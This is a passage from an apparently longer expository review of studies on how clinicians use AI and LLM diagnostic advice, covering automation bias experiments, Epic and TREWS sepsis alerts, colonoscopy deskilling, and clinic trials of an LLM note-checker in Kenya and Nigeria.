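Other experiments test whether clinicians notice when a model is wrong. For the 2023 paper *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

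Participants saw predictions from an ordinary model for some cases and from a model with a built-in bias for others. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Without a model, participants were right 73% of the time.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
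| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. This should have helped participants notice when a biased model was relying on the wrong part of the image, but the small improvement from −11.3 to −9.1 could easily be due to chance.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, also from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect among 27 radiologists reading mammograms. They told the radiologists that an AI had suggested a category for each image, and made 12 of the 50 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly in 20% of cases and the most experienced in only 46%.

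These results are compatible with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight, because a clinician can undervalue advice on average and still follow it when she should not. The radiologists in Dratsch's study also received a definite category, which may be harder to discount than a probability.

### Which mistake costs more

Clinicians can reject good advice or accept bad advice. Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases. The table groups the cases by whether the doctor and the model would each be right on their own, and shows how many the doctor gets right after reading the model's advice.

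| Who is right alone | Cases | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 70 |
| Model only | 20 | 8 |
| Doctor only | 5 | 2 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |

The doctor alone gets 75 cases right, the model alone gets 90, and the doctor with the model's advice gets 80. In 12 cases she rejects correct advice and keeps her own wrong answer, which explains why the two together do worse than the model alone. In 3 other cases she gives up a correct answer to follow wrong advice, which reduces her gain over working alone.

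Across the pooled experiments, combinations beat people alone but fell well short of the AI where it was the stronger partner. In those experiments, rejecting good advice must have cost more in total. But a single piece of bad advice can do more harm than a good one does good. In Jabbour's experiment, the biased model cost 11.3 points and the ordinary one added 2.9. If a share q of the advice came from the biased model, the clinicians would break even when

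2.9 × (1 − q) = 11.3 × q,

which gives q = 20%. With any more biased advice than that, they would have done better without it. A hospital with a reliable model should therefore worry more about doctors ignoring it, while one whose model has an undiscovered fault should worry more about doctors trusting it.

### Doctors with language models

This problem has become more pressing because LLMs now do very well on written cases. In 2024, Goh and colleagues published *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized experiment with 50 American physicians. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the physicians' scores, although the model scored much higher than either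 group when the researchers prompted it themselves.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) tested a more structured approach, in which a customized GPT system and the clinician analysed the case separately and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians did better with this system whether they saw its opinion before or after giving their own.

Google tested its own model, AMIE, on difficult published cases. Clinicians listed up to ten possible diagnoses, and the score was the share of cases where the list included the right one.

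| Model | Clinicians without it | Clinicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Customized GPT system | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| AMIE | 36% (44% with a search engine) | 52% | 59% |

The scores are not comparable between rows because the cases and grading differed. Within every row, clinicians with the model scored lower than the model alone, though chance could explain the difference for the customized system. The physicians in the GPT-4 experiment had no training in using it, whereas the researchers who tested it without physicians had written careful prompts. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how the physicians asked their questions, rather than a refusal to accept the answers.

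Advice seems to help more with treatment decisions, where there may be several good answers. In a second experiment from 2025, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians five cases and asked what they would do next. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. This fits the meta-analysis, where combinations did relatively better at open-ended tasks than at choosing from a fixed set of options.

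Training doctors to use LLMs does not remove the danger of bad advice. In the 2025 paper *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. One group received error-free advice from ChatGPT. The other received ChatGPT advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. The second group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the first.

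Newer models have done even better alone. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, o1 listed the right diagnosis in 78% of 143 difficult published cases and put it first in 52%. It also consistently outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, some using real emergency department cases.

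Written cases probably make doctors look less useful than they are. Someone has already examined the patient and written down the important findings, so the model receives facts that a doctor would normally have to find. The doctor has no information about the patient that the model lacks, so her answer is likely to add little to that of a much stronger model.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft has tested a system that has to gather the facts itself. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of interview. A physician or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. One LLM holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file doesn't include a requested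 test, this LLM makes up a plausible result. Another LLM compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

The system, called MAI-DxO, is a hybrid because doctors helped design the procedure that its LLM follows. The LLM plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses the tests that best tell them apart, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests of little value, and one checks for errors. The table shows the results from 2025, including the estimated cost of visits and tests.

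| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limiting costs | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, for highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, the simulated medical panel either cut costs by more than two thirds at about the same accuracy or raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Across models from several companies, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. But the models alone received only a minimal prompt, and a more careful prompt might have achieved some of the same gain without the panel.

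The LLM that judged the answers was also o3, so its scores could have been biased toward answers from the same model. Nori and colleagues had physicians check 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 from human participants. The physicians disagreed with the judge on only five of the 112, and in four of those the judge had been too strict.

The comparison with physicians was less fair. The physicians were generalists working alone, and the researchers barred them from using search engines or LLMs. In practice, doctors look things up, and cases this unusual normally go to specialists or teams.

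*Science* published updated results on 22 October 2026, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports. This time some physicians could use textbooks and online references, and the benchmark included more typical cases from an emergency department. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these figures:

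| Cases | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no references | 22% | 83% |
| Complex, with references | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency department | 47% | 80% |

The physicians scored 14 points higher with references, which shows how much the earlier restriction had lowered their score. The system's lead was also smaller on the emergency cases, but at 33 points it was still large. Specialist teams again did not take part.

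Dmytro Syzov (2026), in an article for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The medical procedure added some further improvement. Retrieval helped weaker models more than strong ones, so it would be useful to know how much the procedure still adds to the newest models.

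These figures compare physicians with the system, so they don't measure how well physicians do when they use it. If physicians treat its advice as they treated GPT-4's, a hospital's figure would be far below 83%.

### Pooling answers by a fixed rule

A program can avoid the problem of giving doctors advice by collecting the doctor's and the model's answers separately and then combining them. Suppose two doctors and a model each rank three possible causes of a patient's chest pain. The program gives a diagnosis 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third.

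| Place | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Heart attack | Lung clot | Pneumonia |
| Second | Pericarditis | Pericarditis | Pericarditis |
| Third | Acid reflux | Muscle strain | Shingles |

Pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, gets the highest score, 1.5 points, although none of the three members ranked it first. If it is the right answer, the combination is correct where every member's first choice was wrong. This works when members share right answers more often than wrong ones.

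In the 2025 paper *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues pooled more than 40,000 existing physician diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with the answers of five LLMs. Groups that combined physicians and LLMs were more accurate than single physicians, single LLMs, groups of physicians, or groups of LLMs. The researchers attribute this to physicians and LLMs making different mistakes, so that one often supplied the right diagnosis when the other missed it.

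Pooling the doctor's and the model's answers has several advantages over showing the doctor the model's advice. The doctor answers before seeing the model's answer, which keeps their errors from becoming more alike. The pooling rule bases its weights on past accuracy, while a doctor reading advice has to rely on how confident she feels. The rule also determines the final answer, so the doctor can't discard a correct one.

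However, pooling several people's opinions improves accuracy even without a model, and a hospital can rarely ask five doctors about every patient. Pooling a model's answer with one doctor's is a harder test. The models were also older and weaker than today's. If a doctor's typical error on a numerical prediction is 6 and the model's is 4, including her estimate helps only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.67. If the model's error falls to 2, the correlation must be below 0.33. Diagnoses don't follow the averaging formula exactly, but doctors should still add less as models improve, unless they know something the models don't.

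### Deciding in advance who answers

A rule can also assign each case to either the clinician or the model. Suppose a model can recognize which of 1,000 images are easy for it.

| Images | Number | Model is right | Radiologist is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 98% | 95% |
| Hard | 300 | 70% | 80% |

The model alone would get 896 cases right and the radiologist alone 905. If the model answered the easy cases and the radiologist the hard ones, they would get 686 + 240 = 926 right without either changing the other's answers.

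In the 2022 paper *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig and colleagues found complementarity between radiologists and an AI on stored mammograms from German screening. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist across all images. But when it decided only the cases it was confident about and left the rest to radiologists, the combination detected 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than radiologists alone and correctly cleared 1.0 percentage point more of the healthy women. The AI handled 63% of the images.

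In a 2023 paper from Google, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham and colleagues described a program that learned from past cases when to defer to clinicians. It did so at the levels of AI confidence where clinicians had done better than the AI. On stored British mammograms, this rule produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers, without missing more cancers.

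Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude from their radiology experiment that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in weighing advice, it is best to assign each case to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with a range from −0.42 to 0.87, it might well be zero or negative.

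The successful examples used decisions radiologists had made in ordinary work, when they read every image. If a hospital sent them only the hard images, they might read more slowly and carefully, or tire sooner. They would also see far fewer normal images, which could change how readily they suspect cancer. A rule fitted to one hospital's past cases can also send the wrong patients to the model if the scanners or patients change.

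## Observation of systems in routine hospital use

Ward staff receive a model's advice while they are busy with other patients, and they may never learn whether it was right. Researchers can study a system under these conditions by following it after a hospital starts using it. Many have done this with alerts for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. At least 350,000 American adults die in hospital with sepsis each year. Early treatment can save lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses. A learned model therefore keeps scoring every patient, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to act on an alert.

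### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression built on patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, published in Healthcare Innovation, gives the number of encounters as more than 400,000. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

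Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of only 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the results were:

| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Alert and sepsis | 843 |
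| Sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, so doctors had often acted without its help. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that if staff checked a patient again at every alert, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

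The two AUROCs differ partly because they were based on different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to define it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called these codes imprecise but accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order could raise the patient's score, but the resulting warning would be of little use to that doctor.

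Failures also occurred outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and hospitals can adjust it to their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organizations still had the original.

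In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version in 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
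|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and the new version scored higher at every site. In the cases the new version caught, the alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

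The last column makes the results less impressive. The model is unreliable in the first hour, before a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. If those patients count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of cases at Michigan (60% of the 70% that were included). Many of the excluded patients may have been so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

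A hospital can't simply copy another's trigger score, because an alert set at 37, as at Emory, would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model does better with sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, which made up a larger share of cases at Emory and MetroHealth. They did not study whether the alerts reduced deaths.

### TREWS and prompt confirmation

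Researchers at Johns Hopkins University studied deaths after introducing their own alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), at five hospitals. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Roy Adams, Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a 3.3 percentage point lower risk of dying in hospital than those whose alert was not, a relative reduction of 19%. In a companion study, prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order almost two hours earlier.

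Prompt confirmation might save lives, but it may also mark patients who were going to do better anyway. Suppose that it has no effect at all, and that some patients have obvious sepsis while others have vague symptoms and a higher risk of death. (The figures are invented.)

| Patients | Deaths, prompt confirmation | Deaths, late or no confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with obvious sepsis | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
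| 1,000 with vague symptoms | 60 of 300 (20%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| All | 140 of 1,100 (13%) | 160 of 900 (18%) |

Prompt confirmation seems to prevent about five deaths per 100 patients, but only because doctors confirm the easier cases faster. If doctors instead respond fastest to the patients closest to death, prompt confirmation could look less helpful than it is.

Adams, Henry and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting for how patients presented and how ill they were. In the invented example, comparing patients within each row would remove the false benefit. But adjustment corrects only for differences that appear in the records. On a ward with too few nurses, staff may answer alerts late and also be slow with fluids, scans and calls to a surgeon. Adjusting for the patient's blood pressure won't correct for that.

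The comparison also leaves out patients treated without TREWS. Even if promptly confirming an alert saves lives, some of the doctors who did so would have recognized sepsis just as quickly without the alert. The study therefore can't measure how much TREWS adds to doctors' own judgment.

TREWS has since become a commercial product. In April 2026 the American regulator, the FDA, cleared the version sold by Bayesian Health, which draws on 115 facts from the patient's record. According to the FDA (2026) clearance, staff should not use the system's flag as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. As CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* explains, this kind of clearance means the agency considers the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It does not establish that the device saves lives. In September, Bayesian Health (2026)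 announced that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had approved an extra payment for its use.

### How use changes the data

An alert that leads to effective treatment can make a model look less accurate. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Without early treatment, 100 of those 200 would go into shock. Treatment prevents 60 of these cases, so only 40 of the flagged patients do.

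| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors treat flagged patients early |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 100 of 200 (50%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Other patients who go into shock | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
| Share of shock cases that the model flagged | 83% | 67% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but in the second its 60 most useful alerts look like false alarms. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, the model will learn that such patients have a 20% risk. The pneumonia model made the same kind of mistake about asthma. If the hospital treated only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, the alerts and the early treatment would stop, and the number of patients going into shock would rise from 60 to 120.

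A hospital could retrain only on records from before the alerts began, but those records become outdated. It could withhold some alerts at random, which may be hard to justify for a condition that kills quickly. Or it could try to estimate each patient's risk without treatment, which requires the causal assumptions and records of common causes discussed earlier.

Using a model can also make it look more accurate than it is. In the four-site study of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Suppose 40 of 200 flagged patients have sepsis, so 20% of the alerts are correct. If the alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and give antibiotics to 10 of the other flagged patients, whose organs are failing for another reason, the records will show 50 cases of sepsis, and 25% of the alerts will appear correct.

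Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They point out that neither the rate of sepsis nor the routine changed when the new version replaced the old one. That gives some reassurance about the switch, but the old version had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so it could have influenced the earlier records too.

### Detecting polyps without AI

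Routine use may change clinicians as well as data. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres switched it on only on some days, so the researchers could compare the same 19 doctors' performance without it before and after they had become used to it.

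| Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall. A trial run only after the system arrived would have shown a gain of about 3 points from AI (last row), although the doctors had found adenomas at least as often before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomized trials may come from worse performance in the comparison group.

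The two periods also differed because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have been different, and the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on inspection times, which would have helped to test whether doctors rushed inspections. The decline was 15 points for the five female doctors but 3 for the fourteen male ones, and the number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change.

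In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In a reply to published letters, Budzyń and colleagues wrote that they meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

Later studies have not found the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection did not fall in the rooms without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the study team included developers of the AI system.

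Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
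| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 2. The inexperienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI.

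*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Using AI could plausibly reduce skill, but the evidence for this is weak.

Even if doctors lose some skill, patients may still benefit while the AI is available. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. Doctors at the comparison facilities had not been given the system, so the difference between the groups can't be explained by AI having weakened those doctors' skills.

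### Relying on the clinician to catch errors

A doctor's loss of skill would matter most in the cases the model gets wrong. Suppose the model marks 80 of every 100 adenomas, a doctor working alone finds 70, and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 20% × 30%, or 6 in 100. If the doctor alone comes to find only 55, together they miss 20% × 45%, or 9 in 100.

A hospital that tracked only the combined result might not notice detection slipping from 94% to 91%. But the doctor would now catch 11 instead of 14 of the 20 adenomas that the AI misses, and if the system failed, she would find 55 of all 100 instead of 70. If doctor and AI tend to miss the same adenomas, the combination is less safe than these figures suggest.

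In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who spend less effort on spotting polyps may use that effort better elsewhere, for instance to expose more of the bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. Nobody has yet shown how much practice is needed to preserve those skills.

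### Drift, workload and ignored alerts

A model can also get worse while its code stays the same, a problem known as drift. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients who triggered Epic's original alert each day rose from 9% to 21% as the pandemic arrived. Many patients with COVID-19 had the fever and fast breathing that the model associated with sepsis. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. An experiment with a fixed set of cases would not have revealed the problem.

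Workload is also hard to reproduce in an experiment. With the second version of Epic's sepsis model, staff would have to check between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. At five minutes per check, each case would take roughly two to three hours to find. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would considerably reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

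Staff may ignore alerts. With TREWS, clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those, or about a third of all alerts. Emergency department staff, and those who had dealt with an alert before, were more likely to respond. These are high rates of use, and they could be far lower in a hospital where staff have less training or trust the system less. The same model would then help patients less, even if its AUROC were just as high.

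Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports that Nahass and colleagues tried to avoid the delay by having Epic's general warning score for deteriorating patients automatically trigger calls to the rapid response team, staff who treat patients in sudden danger. The automatic calls were associated with more visits by the team and fewer deaths in hospital.

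Such a result doesn't depend on which doctors confirm alerts quickly, but it can't show that the model's predictions saved lives. Hospitals often introduce an alert together with staff training, new treatment protocols and closer attention from managers, any of which might help patients. In the Leeds team's eight-hospital study, a paper form accounted for much of the improvement that came with the computer system.

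## Trials with patients in working clinics

A randomized trial can isolate a model's effect by giving all clinicians the same training and records system but switching the model on for only half of them. Researchers have run such trials on LLMs, cancer screening software and dosing programs.

### An LLM that checks notes in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of the patients. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave 52 of these officers a tool called AI Consult, while another 51 used the same electronic records without it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

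AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the consultation. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one, and the officer can ignore its advice. Its instructions cover Kenya's treatment guidelines and define how serious a problem must be for each colour, so the tool contains domain knowledge before the officer adds her own.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure. The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 patients who took part.

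| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Went into hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult, but after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1 (no effect), so the trial did not show that the tool helped patients.

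### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. Without adjustment, the odds ratio is

(102/4,591) / (94/4,560) = 1.08,

which points in the opposite direction from 0.77. The likely reason is that the two groups of patients came from different clinics. The researchers randomized officers, not patients, and some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

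The invented figures below show how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 84 of 3,000 (2.8%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 39 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 94 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

In each clinic, failure is over 20% less common with the tool. Overall, failure is more common with the tool because three quarters of the patients in the tool group come from the clinic with sicker patients. Adjusting for the clinic removes this distortion, and adjusting for the officer keeps one busy officer with many failures from having too much influence on the result.

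The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer comparison, but it is imprecise. It corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large effect for a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, thinks a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

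### Better notes without clearly better care

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. Officers with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. For example, if half of the treatment plans written without the tool reached a certain grade, about 63% of those written with it would.

Measures of what officers did for particular conditions showed no such improvement.

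| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision about antibiotics for a fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Young children assessed for malnutrition who received the diagnosis | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |
| Malaria drugs given without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |

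Chance could explain all of these differences, and some of the groups were too small to detect a moderate benefit. But the notes may also have improved more than the care did. Officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into their notes, and raters may rate a fuller note more highly even if the patient gets the same treatment. Raters who see only the note also can't tell what the officer overlooked.

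Officers often didn't follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases. This resembles the experiments in which clinicians with a strong model did worse than the model alone.

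One possible saving was on antibiotics, where spending was $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult. The LLM cost $0.04 per patient, not counting costs such as installing and maintaining the system. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

### The earlier study of AI Consult

An earlier study had also found better ratings without a clear benefit to patients. From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits, and physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

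The ratings were not very reliable. When two physicians rated the same visit for diagnostic error, their agreement scored 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain this difference, and more than 60% of patients did not respond.

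The two studies also differed in how strongly managers encouraged clinicians to use the tool. In the first month of the earlier study, before Penda began coaching its clinicians, the reduction in diagnostic errors was only 6%. Coaching included telling clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, which is closer to the way many clinics would adopt it.

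The earlier study may also have improved the performance of the later trial's control group. Clinicians with AI Consult gradually made fewer of the mistakes that trigger a red alert, so they may have learned from it. The trial began only four days after that study ended, so any control officers who had used the tool in the earlier study may have kept some of what they learned.

Even a real fall in errors could be hard to see in patients' outcomes. Suppose that treatment fails in 20 of every 1,000 patients, that a third of these failures result from treatment errors, and that the tool prevents 13% of those errors. It would then prevent about

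20 × 1/3 × 0.13 = 0.9

failures per 1,000 patients. To detect a fall from 20 to 19 per 1,000 reliably, a trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group. (The one third is invented. Most people with a cold recover whatever the officer writes, so the true share could be lower.)

### Reviewers who had seen the patients in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had care judged by physicians who had examined the patients, rather than from notes. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, a community health worker first saw the patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after an LLM commented on it. A physician then examined the patient separately and provided the actual treatment. Later, the physician rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

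No patient received treatment based on the LLM's advice. The study therefore measured the quality of plans, not what happened to patients.

After getting the LLM's advice, the 21 health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients. They reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of consultations. The physicians saw much less improvement. The table gives their ratings for the about 450 patients in this comparison.

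| Problem in the plan | Before LLM advice | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in treatment | 64.2% | −0.9 |
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 |
| Missing medication | 38.3% | −2.5 |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 |
| Incorrect or unnecessary medication | 20.8% | +0.4 |

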